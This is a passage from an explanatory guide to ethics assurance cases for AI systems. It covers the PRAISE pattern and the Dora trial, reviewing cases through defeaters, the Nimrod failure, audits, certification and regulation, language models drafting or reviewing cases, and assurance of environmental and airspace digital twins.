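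PRAISE adds a step for resolving the conflict. The team would weigh the effect on patients whom the simple model misses against the effect on patients and nurses who couldn't check the complex one, and then look for an adjustment. For example, the team might use the simple model and have a nurse recheck unflagged patients in the group it serves worse.

A team can write rules in advance for conflicts that recur during use. Habli and colleagues suggest a method called SLEEC, which turns social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms into rules for a system. Their example is a robot that helps people dress at home and can also control the curtains. Closing the curtains while the user is undressed protects their privacy, but it goes against their autonomy if they want daylight. One possible rule is to close the curtains unless the user asks otherwise. SLEEC includes a formal language and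 software for encoding such rules, which is useful because a long list can easily contain contradictions.

*Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026) proposes a more mathematical method, using drones that keep birds away from runways as its example. The method combines scoring and optimisation with moral judgement and subjects both to scrutiny. But the paper lists defining the scores and resolving moral tensions among the remaining fundamental challenges, so someone still has to decide what matters more.

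### The Dora trial and later revisions

Kaas and colleagues carried out the first trial of PRAISE on a real system, Dora, made by the company Ufonia. Dora telephones patients for routine clinical conversations, for example after cataract surgery. At the time, 12 NHS trusts had commissioned it. In one review of its calls, 742 patients completed the conversation, and 445 of them (60%) then needed no appointment with a clinician.

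In four workshops applying the pattern, the researchers found that earlier work had examined the risks to patients, hospitals and the developer more thoroughly than the risks to clinicians. If Dora takes the easy calls, trainees may lose practice and experienced staff may see only difficult cases, which could hasten burnout. Individual clinicians generally can't refuse the system, yet they may get the blame when it fails. Control also trades off directly against efficiency, because a clinician can't supervise Dora making 80 calls at once.

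The matrices also showed that even patients who can't use Dora, perhaps because they don't speak English, may benefit from the time it frees. In one cataract service, the average wait for follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four after Dora's introduction. These patients could still receive worse care than others, so the team suggested offering them a human call instead, or a number to ring with concerns. For clinicians, the team also suggested clearer rules on responsibility and more training opportunities.

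The team found no clear case of an unacceptable combination of risk and benefit. However, this finding assumed that the limits on autonomy were not "undue", a question the team had been unable to answer. Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia, and the workshops involved only the team itself. Sessions with patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators were still to come. The team also left out environmental damage to keep the study manageable.

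Porter and colleagues had set three early tests for PRAISE: people can use it in practice, it reveals issues other methods would miss, and it leads to changes that make a system's effects more equitable. The trial is fair evidence that a team of specialists can use the pattern. It is only weak evidence that the pattern reveals issues other methods would miss, because nobody applied another method to Dora for comparison. On the third test, the team proposed changes but didn't report whether anyone made them or whether they helped.

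Habli and colleagues have since made PRAISE part of a larger pattern, the BIG argument. They put an adapted version of it at the top of a complete safety case for an AI system, above arguments about the wider system and its AI models. Engineers therefore have to show that they haven't made the system safer by unjustifiably compromising fairness or autonomy. But the pattern's official web page, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, lists Dora as the only evaluation of PRAISE.

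## Independent review, audit and certification

Only the research team took part in the workshops on Dora. The team's findings may be right, but people who build a case tend to notice what supports it. An independent reviewer's job is to look for reasons the case might fail.

### How a reviewer attacks a case

Kelly, who set out the six steps for building a case, also proposed four stages for reviewing one, described in *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that the diagram follows the rules of its notation, checks that the author has written enough for a reader to follow the reasoning, and then criticises the argument itself. The early stages can take most of the time. A safety case for air traffic control may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and reviewers who have to find the argument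 in that much material may end up commenting mainly on its presentation.

In the last stage the reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of the case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) treats this search as essential to assurance, as the search for hazards is to safety engineering, and describes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. In the triage hospital, the night-shift figures rebut the goal claim because they show a gap of four percentage points where the claim allows two. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, though the claim may still be true. The test on only 400 patients from each group had this fault. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad et al., 2024) uses three categories, and a reviewer should look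 for doubts in each of them, which are the claim, the evidence and the inference from evidence to claim.

To question the evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether it can distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure they suggest compares how probable the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false:

weight = (P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c))

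A weight near 1 means the evidence strongly supports the claim, a weight near 0 means it is useless, and a negative weight means it counts against the claim. Suppose the hospital argues that its tool is fair because no patient complained in the first year. A reviewer might put the probability of a year without complaints at 0.9 if the tool is fair and 0.8 if it isn't, since few patients know that software scored them. The weight is 0.1 / 1.7, or about 0.06. For a favourable result in a large test on fresh records, the two probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1, giving a weight of 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these judgements, and rating them as low, medium or high is enough to show that the lack of complaints is very weak evidence of fairness.

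The reviewer tests the link by assuming that every supporting claim is true and asking whether the claim above could still be false. In the triage case it could, because agency nurses work at night without the tool. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to close such gaps with a side claim supported by its own evidence. Here, the side claim would be that staff use the tool for every adult patient on every shift. In an unfinished case, a placeholder claim with no evidence can mark the gap so that nobody mistakes the draft for a complete argument. Some gaps will remain in ethical cases, since nobody can prove that a list of the ways to be unfair is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby accept these gaps where there is no alternative, provided the author acknowledges them.

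Small doubts also add up. If a goal depends on 20 independent claims and the reviewer is 99% sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is only about 82%. This figure shows the risk but isn't a precise measure of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of 12 methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases, all of which gave implausible results after small changes to their own examples.

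### Answering a defeater

The author of the case has to respond to each defeater. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, the author can show that the doubt is mistaken, or change the system or the case to remove it. Otherwise the doubt remains, and someone has to decide consciously whether to accept it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these rules to a case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks, which included the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day. If nobody can remove or reduce a significant doubt about that claim, the case fails. But the paper points out that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for how much evidence is enough, so the outcome depends a good deal on who accepts the remaining doubts. A hospital manager who accepts them is accepting a risk to other people, so patients' representatives should see the list of remaining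 doubts before the manager signs it.

Often the best answer to an objection is to narrow the claim. The hospital could restrict its goal claim to day shifts, which would make the claim true but leave out night patients. The hospital should then state that it has no evidence of fairness at night. Otherwise an author can escape every objection by shrinking the claim until it covers only the patients for whom the tool works.

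A record of defeaters lets later reviewers see which objections people have raised and how well the team answered them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, derived 16 criteria for such a record from 46 papers and arranged them on a one-page card. A card for the night shift might read as follows.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt, and how did it arise? | Agency nurses have no login for the tool. A night nurse noticed this when reading the draft case. |
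| Where does it apply? | Night shifts, with every version of the model. It affects the goal claim directly. |
| Why does it matter? | Without the tool, staff miss 12% of endangered patients instead of 4%, and patients from poorer areas come more often at night. |
| Who raised it, and who answered it? | A nurse with six years of night work raised it. The head of emergency medicine answered. |
| How did the hospital respond? | It gave agency nurses logins and checked a month of login records. |
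| What risk remains? | A nurse on a first shift may still be waiting for a login. |
| What should reopen it? | A new staffing agency, or any night when staff score fewer than 95% of adult patients. |

Gohar and colleagues also want the card to keep rejected arguments, because these can be as informative as accepted ones and give auditors evidence missing from the finished case. They tried the cards on two case studies but haven't yet tested them with users, so it is unknown whether reviewers who use them find more faults.

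A reviewer who looks for defeaters one at a time may still think about the case the way its author does. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the top claim is false. The second team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. At the triage hospital, it might start from the claim that the tool has made care less equal and look for patients whose care would prove it. A team that works alone may produce many irrelevant objections, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose starting from the original case and turning its claims into possible doubts. They report some success in training engineers and managers in Assurance 2.0, but this doesn't show that the method leads to safer or fairer systems.

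### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case. In his 2009 review, which Burr and Leslie quote, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and described its production as a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

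According to the review, the people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as a way to document that conclusion. BAE Systems, which drew up the case, left many hazards open or unclassified, often with only a vague recommendation for further work, and didn't tell its customer how many there were. The defence company QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports.

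On paper, the Nimrod safety case had most of what a good case needs, including a list of hazards and an outside check. But nobody seriously considered that its main claim might be false, and people signed it off with items still unfinished. An ethics case can go wrong in the same way. A hospital that has used a score for ten years without a scandal may assume the score is fair and ask its staff to write a case saying so.

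Burr and Leslie attribute part of the failure to the organisation's culture and think it would be premature to give up on assurance cases because of it. That is reasonable, but it also means that adopting the method will not protect an organisation with a similar culture. Even a list of defeaters can become paperwork if people close each entry by promising further work. A reviewer can test for this by choosing ten closed defeaters at random and asking to see what changed because of each one. The reviewer can also ask when an objection last delayed a launch or altered a claim. If no objection ever has, the system may be excellent, but it is more likely that nobody has looked hard for problems.

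### Audits and certificates

A hospital that wants an outside check can buy several different things, which suppliers often advertise in similar language.

| Check | What the checker examines | Criteria | Access | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Any system or process the organisation chooses | The organisation's own principles and policies, and relevant law | Potentially everything, including staff and unreleased versions | Whether the auditors were free to criticise their employer |
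| External audit | Whatever the contract or law specifies | Criteria agreed beforehand or set by a regulator | What the contract, law or organisation allows | Everything outside the agreed scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The organisation's system for managing its AI work | The requirements of the standard | Policies, records, interviews and a sample of activities | Whether any particular AI system is fair or safe |
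| IEEE CertifAIEd for a product | One AI system in a stated use | Criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy | Evidence about the system that the applicant supplies | Other ethical questions, other uses and later versions |

Internal auditors can act earliest, examining a design before release while it is still cheap to change. They can also see commercial secrets that a company wouldn't show to outsiders. But the people they criticise may influence their careers. An internal audit is more credible if the auditors report to the board rather than to the project manager, and if the board has to respond to their findings in writing.

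External auditors are less dependent on the organisation, but the organisation usually chooses and pays them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, tests only that and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report for an endorsement of the whole system. If the auditing firm helped to design the controls, it is also assessing its own work. An auditor of the triage tool can test the supplier's claim by running the model on records the supplier has never seen, but can check little more than the arithmetic if given only the supplier's summary.

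ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. It requires the organisation to set objectives, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Independent certification bodies, rather than ISO, issue the certificates. An auditor would check that the triage supplier has a procedure for assessing bias, follows it and keeps records. The supplier could pass even if its tool detected 80% of deteriorating patients in one group and 66% in another, as long as the supplier had measured the gap and dealt with it according to its own procedure. The hospital should read the scope of the certificate, which may cover only one of the supplier's offices or products.

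The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* comes closer to supporting an ethical claim because it assesses the AI system itself against ethical criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A system could meet all of these criteria and still fail under PRAISE, which also considers benefits, the distribution of risk and people's autonomy. The IEEE Standards Association also certifies individual professionals under the same name. A supplier can use that certificate as evidence of an employee's training, but not of its product's ethics.

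Any of these results can serve as evidence in an assurance case, with a warrant that explains what the result supports. The ISO certificate might support a property claim that the supplier investigates reports of bias, but it couldn't support the claim that the tool misses equal shares of patients from rich and poor areas.

### Law and policy in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage and the selection of job applicants. For most uses on the list, and usually for selecting job applicants, the provider carries out the assessment itself by checking its own quality management and technical documents, then signs a declaration. An independent organisation, called a notified body, takes part for some biometric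 systems and for many products whose own safety laws already require one. A triage tool sold as a medical device will therefore often get an outside examination.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Corrêa and Mönig explain that once the duties apply, most violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of yearly global turnover. Until then, a buyer who wants evidence that a high-risk system meets the Act's standards has to ask for it in the contract. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace the conformity assessment, though some of the same records may be useful for both.

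Britain has concentrated on building a market for assurance. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted more than 524 companies that sell AI assurance and valued their contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion in 2024. It thought that contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to AI adoption. Third-party firms, which check other companies' systems, made up a relatively small part of the market. The government proposed to raise quality through the assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, rather than by licensing firms.

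The government that published the roadmap has since left office. The official website now attributes it to the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government" and keeps it among historic policy papers, which doesn't establish whether the present government will follow the plan. A British hospital should treat the roadmap as a record of what the previous government intended, and shouldn't assume that anyone offering AI assurance has met an official standard.

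The White House released an accord with large AI companies on 29 September 2026. According to Desai, its terms are that developers should monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work, with an independent committee of the board overseeing the findings. However, the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with checks of very different quality. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and a separate review of the assessors' work.

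Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as *Fortune* disclosed when it published her article. Anyone can check her criticism, whatever her commercial interest, by looking for a definition in the accord. Her interest matters more for the remedy. As well as protecting buyers from incompetent assessors, strict qualifications and accreditation would protect established firms from new competitors, including university groups and charities that might examine a system on behalf of the people it affects.

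Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the American professional body for accountants and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have jointly launched a certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai adds that it combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Frequent retesting is an improvement on a certificate that goes unchecked for years. But business risk is the risk to the company that uses the system, which may not include harm to other people. For example, if a hospital's tool misses a patient and the family never finds out why, the hospital may lose no money.

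### Ethics washing

Critics of AI ethics describe much of it as ethics washing, in which an organisation uses ethical language or procedures to make a harmful project look respectable. Assurance cases could serve this purpose well, because a diagram with numbered claims looks more rigorous than a page of principles. Burr and Leslie acknowledge this danger but argue that an assurance case exposes its reasoning, so critics are more likely to spot an incomplete argument and can then press for improvements or use the law to hold the organisation to account. They add that the team has to connect its actions to its justifications at every stage of the project, which is harder to do superficially than publishing a set of values.

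The first part of the reply depends on somebody outside the organisation reading the case. If the hospital publishes the triage case, a night nurse, a patients' group or a journalist could ask about the night shift. They can't do that if it publishes only a summary saying that it has completed an ethical assurance case. Such a summary is no easier to check than a statement that the tool is fair, and it may be worse, because naming a rigorous method makes the claim more convincing.

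The second part of the reply can hold even if the argument is kept secret, since a team may discover its own mistakes while writing it. But the Nimrod team also had to connect its evidence to its conclusions, and it still produced a poor case. Without outside readers, this discipline depends entirely on the people accused of ethics washing.

There are sometimes good reasons not to publish everything, since patient records are private and details of a security system could help an attacker. Burr and Leslie propose letting independent auditors see the sensitive parts, but this answers the charge only if the public knows who the auditors were, who paid them, what they saw and what they criticised. The hospital can also publish the claims, the warrants, the list of defeaters and the test results for large groups without revealing anything about an individual. Explaining why a test is relevant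 to patients seldom reveals how the model works, even if a supplier objects that the warrants are commercially valuable.

Publication also has limits, because an organisation with ten systems can publish only the case for the best one, or release so many documents that nobody finds the weak point. A public list of all its systems, showing which have a case and who has reviewed it, would expose selective publication. A summary that refers to numbered claims would help patients and other readers find weak points among many documents, as long as they can send objections to someone who must reply by a set date.

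### When to reopen a case

A reviewer's approval applies to the system and its setting as they were at the time of the review. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and after someone identifies an unanticipated risk. The organisation should also monitor the system, collect feedback from operators and others, and watch for new regulations. In the triage case, four kinds of event would affect different parts of the argument.

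| Event | Example | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The supplier replaces version 4.1 with version 4.2 | Every test result for the old version, and the claims about explanations |
| New use | Staff begin to use the tool for children | The context, the goal claim and the choice of comparison, then everything below them |
| Drift | A local clinic closes, and patients arrive sicker than before | The assumption that patients resemble those in the records |
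| Incident | A patient with a low-risk score needs intensive care | The claims connected with the cause, and any others that the same fault could affect |

Model updates and new uses are easy to recognise if someone reports them. The supplier has an incentive to call every update minor, so the contract should require the supplier to report every update and let the hospital decide which ones matter. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment.

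Drift has no obvious starting date, so the hospital needs a rule, set in advance, for when to reopen the case. Suppose 40 patients from the poorest areas deteriorate each month and the tool normally gives 4% of them a low-risk score. The hospital could reopen the case whenever the tool misses five or more of these patients in a month. If nothing has changed, this happens by chance in about 2% of months, or roughly once in four years. If the true rate has risen to 12%, the rule has a 53% chance of catching the change in the first month and about a 90% chance within three months. A limit of four misses would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. The choice depends on whether an unnecessary review is worse than another month of missed patients, and the hospital can discuss that with patients before the first alarm.

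A single incident may reveal a defeater nobody had considered, even though it doesn't refute a claim about error rates. The triage claim, for example, allows for some missed patients. But the man's breathing rate, entered as 16 instead of 26, shows that the test results depend on correct typing, which the assurance case never mentioned. The team should then check how often staff mistype readings, and whether it happens more in some groups than in others.

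Repeating the whole review after every small change would be too expensive. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes marking the claims most likely to need new evidence. After a software update, a new feature or a persistent alert, the team starts with the marked claims, repeats simple checks automatically and leaves complex or important ones to human reviewers. For example, a triage team could rerun its comparison of detection rates overnight for each new version, but it would still have to ask nurses whether they understood the new explanations.

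Keeping an assurance case up to date is harder with AI agents, which can change their own tools and ways of working. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that assurance cases assume a fairly stable system whose changes people manage, while an agentic system may change too fast for anyone to update its case by hand. The paper recommends tracking the authority people have delegated to the system, the evidence the system produced itself and the events that would invalidate the argument. A hospital may find it simpler to limit what the agent can change without permission. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, also builds update triggers into its templates and notes gaps in the post-deployment evidence that cases use.

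An assurance case for a hospital tool should have an expiry date. If nobody renews the case by then, the hospital has to stop describing the tool as assured. Without an expiry date, people can't tell a forgotten case from a recently checked one.

### AI that drafts or reviews assurance cases

Because much of this work is slow and expensive, researchers have tried giving it to language models. Early evidence that this works was weak. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), by two NASA researchers, found 14 works on the subject, eight of which described a study of whether the approach worked. Some of these studies quizzed a model about notation, but the answers are in online manuals. Others asked a model to reproduce published arguments or defeaters, which it may have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had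 shown that the models' abilities extend to full safety arguments.

A more realistic test came from a small company that makes a wildfire monitor with cameras and sensors. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires the company to assess the product's security itself. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that searched the company's documents and drafted 70 assurance cases covering seven of the Act's requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 307 (86%) had a reference to a source. The other 49 had none, which may help the company find missing documents.

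Ikhwantri and colleagues did not check whether the evidence was correct, and a reference shows only where a statement is supposed to come from, not whether the source supports it. The 307 references came from only 42 sources, an average of about seven references per source, so an error in one document could spread through many cases. A second model, used to judge whether one statement supported another, was right 88% of the time on records from an independent auditor. That is promising, but the test contained only a few dozen pairs of statements, all about the same product. The product's manager rated how well the model's highlighted words explained its judgements, giving an average of 3.06 out of 5.

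Language models can also suggest defeaters, which seems a safer task because a person can ignore a bad suggestion. Telling which suggestions are good is harder. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) used 171 AI-generated defeaters for two cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored each defeater on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

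Even where the figure was lowest, for the reasons behind the cruise-control defeaters, the experts gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. But both gave the top score most of the time, so they would have agreed in about 57% of cases by chance alone. Scores that match no more often than chance don't provide a firm standard. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software on the defeaters about which the experts agreed, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84 (a measure that combines missed items and false alarms, with 1 as the best score). The software is more consistent than the experts, but it learned from the easier examples, and its consistency doesn't correct any mistakes the experts shared.

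Yu and colleagues had four models review four assurance cases against each of Kelly's four stages, with three styles of instruction and five repetitions, which produced 960 reviews. The models' average ratings were similar, but their ratings of particular cases differed. Agreement between them ran from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 again means chance. With detailed instructions, the reviews were mostly coherent and informative. One model correctly reported that a case for an infusion pump had no evidence for its claim about giving patients too much of a drug. Another wrongly reported that the claim about giving too little was also unsupported, apparently because it confused two claims with the same label. The models also criticised documents they had not received.

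These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the error rates may no longer hold. The missing documents are a more lasting problem. The triage case doesn't mention that agency nurses lack logins, so no model could identify this from the case alone. A model could generate the useful question of whether staff use the tool on every shift, but somebody would still have to go to the ward to find out.

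In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), Bloomfield, who co-wrote Assurance 2.0, distinguishes people who produce good cases despite struggling from those who produce them because they struggle. If teams notice their mistakes through the effort of writing the argument, an automatic draft may remove the most useful part of the work. Graydon and Lehman likewise warn that thinking is the hard part, and that people may be worse at supervising a machine's argument than at writing one themselves.

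A hospital could reduce this risk by having its reviewers write their own list of defeaters before they see the model's suggestions. Researchers can measure whether the suggestions then add anything. Graydon and Lehman ask whether a simple checklist of common defeaters might work as well. Researchers could test this by planting 20 faults in a realistic case, giving some reviewers a model and others a checklist, and recording how many faults each group finds and how long it takes.

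## Applying the methods to environmental models and digital twins

The hospital knows within a day whether a patient with a low-risk score became critically ill, but a team that predicts sea ice, floods or habitats may wait years to learn whether its predictions were right. The team may also have no instruments where errors do the most harm, and it can forget the people affected because its data describe water, ice or animals. *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2021) rejects the common belief that environmental science is immune to the harms AI has caused elsewhere.

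### How data about nature become unfair to people

American reports of hail and tornadoes cluster around cities and roads, because somebody has to see a storm to report it. A model that learns from these reports may predict too few storms in the countryside. Testing it on more reports won't reveal the problem, since missing a storm that nobody reported doesn't count as an error.

Instrument networks also have gaps. McGovern and colleagues point out that holes in the US weather radar network can leave some populations under-represented, illustrating this with a map of radar coverage and the Black population of the south-east. The US government has just over 1,100 air quality sensors, spread fairly evenly. Private buyers have installed more than 5,500 cheaper ones, in areas that are significantly whiter and richer than the national average. Combining the two networks would give six times as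 many sensors as the government has alone, but about five-sixths of them would be private.

Even a place with sensors can get poor predictions if its conditions are unusual. A model that forecast sunlight across Oklahoma made larger errors in the Panhandle, the dry strip in the far west of the state, because little of its training data came from there. The average error for the whole state would largely hide this difference.

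Extreme events are rare, and they can destroy the equipment that measures them. One Oklahoma weather station recorded a gust of 151 miles per hour in 2011 and was wrecked. If a river floods to a certain height once a century on average, the chance that 30 years of records contain no such flood is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Most teams with records of that length would therefore be unable to test their model against a flood that high.

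Old records may also describe conditions that no longer exist. Antarctic sea ice grew for decades until 2015, but in the winter of 2023 it covered over two million square kilometres less than usual. The British Antarctic Survey (2024) calculated that this would be a one-in-2,000-year event without climate change and was four times as likely with it. DEFIANT (2026), a research project on Antarctic sea ice, gives the period of extreme lows as "2023-present". The British Antarctic Survey also helped develop a forecasting system that learns from past ice conditions. Byrne, in *IceNet*, presents it as a tool for safe shipping and conservation. If such a system had learned only from the decades of growth, its accuracy in those decades would be little help in judging the risk to a ship's crew now.

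A team that predicts habitats for 2045 can't wait for the outcome. It can build the model from records up to 2000 and check its predictions against the habitats of 2025, although this tests only the kinds of change that have already happened. Comparing versions of a model is another partial check. A company gave Seattle three versions of an AI system that predicted the damage from a hypothetical magnitude 7.0 earthquake, and the three maps differed enormously. McGovern and colleagues attribute this to different data sources and to programming errors, such as counting each flat in a tower as a separate building. The city had to redo nearly finished plans for emergency shelters, but the comparison had revealed the problem before an earthquake did. With only the first version, the city might have put its shelters in the wrong places.

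### The digital twins project

The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins project (TEA-DT) applied assurance cases to digital twins, which are models that keep receiving data from the real thing. A flood twin, for example, might update its model of a river every few minutes. The Alan Turing Institute led the project, which began in February 2024 as six months of exploratory research. Its partners included the University of York and the Digital Twin Hub, a network for people who work on twins. According to the Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins*, the aims were to develop the TEA platform, put the Gemini Principles into practice and involve people working on real twins.

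*The Gemini Principles* (Centre for Digital Built Britain, 2018) sets out nine principles to guide a planned national digital twin. Three concern a twin's purpose (public good, value and insight) and three concern trust (security, openness and quality). The other three concern how a twin functions. It should connect with other twins, have clear ownership and governance, and adapt as technology and society change.

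The Centre for Digital Built Britain also says that a twin's accuracy must be "suited to its purpose". An error of 30 centimetres in a predicted water level may be acceptable for deciding which roads to close, but not for deciding whether to raise a flood wall by 20 centimetres.

The project worked on a different goal in each field: explainability in healthcare, safety in infrastructure and accuracy in environmental modelling (Burr, Anderson and colleagues, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins*, 2024). Accuracy can be an ethical goal as well as a technical one. In the American examples, the ethical problem was largely that the model was less accurate for some people than for others.

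### The draft accuracy pattern

The TEA-DT project's *Accuracy Argument Pattern*, a draft for the natural environment workshop, uses four strategies to support the goal claim that the twin "provides sufficiently accurate representations across all operational use cases". The table's examples are for an invented twin of a river valley with a town downstream and villages upstream.

| Strategy | What the team has to show | Example |
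|---|---|---|
| Data | The data are accurate, complete, timely and consistent, and the team has documented how it combines them | A technician checks every river gauge by hand each month |
| Utility | In each use, the twin represents normal, extreme and changing conditions accurately and gives results that people can act on | Separate error figures for ordinary days, floods and the spring thaw |
| Verification and validation | The twin meets its specification and outside benchmarks, is robust, and suits its users | Tests on floods that the team kept out of training, and a trial with duty officers |
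| Sustainability | The team has dealt with biases and monitors the twin for drift and errors | A yearly comparison of errors upstream and downstream |

Sustainability here means that the twin stays accurate and causes no unintended harm. The strategy contains nothing about energy or carbon.

The pattern's most useful feature is its separate claims for normal and extreme conditions. Suppose the flood twin's error is 10 centimetres on 99 days out of 100 and 80 centimetres on the one day the river floods. The average error is only 10.7 centimetres, so a team that reported the average could call the twin accurate even though it fails during floods, when accuracy matters most.

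None of the data strategy's claims covers where the sensors are, which is a serious gap. If all the gauges stand near the town, the data can be accurate, timely and consistent even though none of it covers the villages. A team might deal with this under bias, but only if it recognises missing gauges as a bias. The instructions do tell workshop participants to assume that many relevant claims are missing.

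The claim about external validation has a different problem. The pattern supports the statement that the twin is robust with a single claim, that the team has validated the twin in an environment "not sufficiently varied" from the one in the training data. Read literally, this requires test conditions close to the training conditions. Such a test can show that the twin works in familiar conditions, but robustness means that it keeps working when conditions change. A twin trained on data from gentle lowland rivers could pass a test on another lowland river in a mild year and still fail in a severe storm.

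The wording may be a slip for "sufficiently varied", but a team that copies the pattern could use the wrong evidence without noticing. Even the corrected phrase would leave open how varied is enough. A better claim for the flood twin would be:

*On the five highest floods on record, which the team kept out of training, and on three rivers steeper than any in the training data, the error in peak water level stays below 30 centimetres.*

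Passing on all five floods would still be modest evidence, because the twin's true success rate on such floods could be as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level. The team should therefore also state the highest water level on which it has tested the twin, and warn duty officers whenever a forecast goes above it.

### What people who work on twins reported

*TEA-DT Community Pulse Check* (Arana, Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who develop, study or govern digital twins. The Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results* reports that 68% of respondents carried out assurance in-house, mostly with teams that did not specialise in it, and only 6% used outside services. Respondents focused more on technical and economic performance than on ethical and legal matters, and 72% said their organisation had no established definition or framework for trustworthy and ethical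 twins.

Of the respondents, 48% thought a tool for building structured arguments would increase trust in their digital twins, 38% were interested but wanted to know more, and 14% saw no value in it. Most respondents rated all the Gemini Principles as very or extremely relevant, but many found them only moderately valuable in practice. One wrote that "it is hard to objectively measure public good".

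The Alan Turing Institute's *Survey Methodology and Information* reports a sample of 50 people, 33 of them in the UK, recruited through newsletters and social media. With a random sample of that size, the 48% figure would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This sample wasn't random, and people who already cared about assurance may have been more likely to answer. The institute was also developing the kind of tool it asked about. Only one respondent worked in environment and conservation and one in water, so the survey can't show how environmental teams assure their models.

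### A more developed case for UK airspace

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, applied the same method to a digital twin of the UK airspace that aircraft use between airports. The Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, built the twin to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft. Burr is one of the paper's authors, so the study isn't an independent trial of the method.

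The case's goal claim is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Unlike the draft pattern, the case defines each term. Accuracy is how closely the twin matches recorded data, and fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether anything is missing. The intended use is to predict what would happen if an agent gave a certain instruction, and the claim does not cover live air traffic control.

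The argument has four steps, ordered by how information moves through the system. The team first compares its stored data with the real world, then the twin's replay of past flights with the stored data, and then predicted flight paths with the replay. The last step covers the AI agents that use the predictions. Each step depends on the one before, and the separate comparisons help the team find where an error began. For instance, if the replay shows an aircraft on the wrong route, the fault isn't in the prediction model.

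Keane and colleagues give two detailed examples of evidence. In the first, the language model GPT-5 writes practice scenarios with between 2 and 30 aircraft. The pass mark is 100% because a scenario that doesn't match the request is useless. GPT-5 reached it after receiving feedback on its errors. The second example compares predicted and real descents of Boeing 737-800s. The predicted and real descent times differed by 31.8 seconds, measured by how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other. The team set no pass mark and relied partly on whether the distributions looked similar, so a reader can't tell whether 31.8 seconds is good enough.

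The paper describes the case as a map of the evidence the team still has to produce, and doesn't claim that the twin has been assured. It leaves out ethics, safety and security. An environmental team could copy some parts of the case more easily than others.

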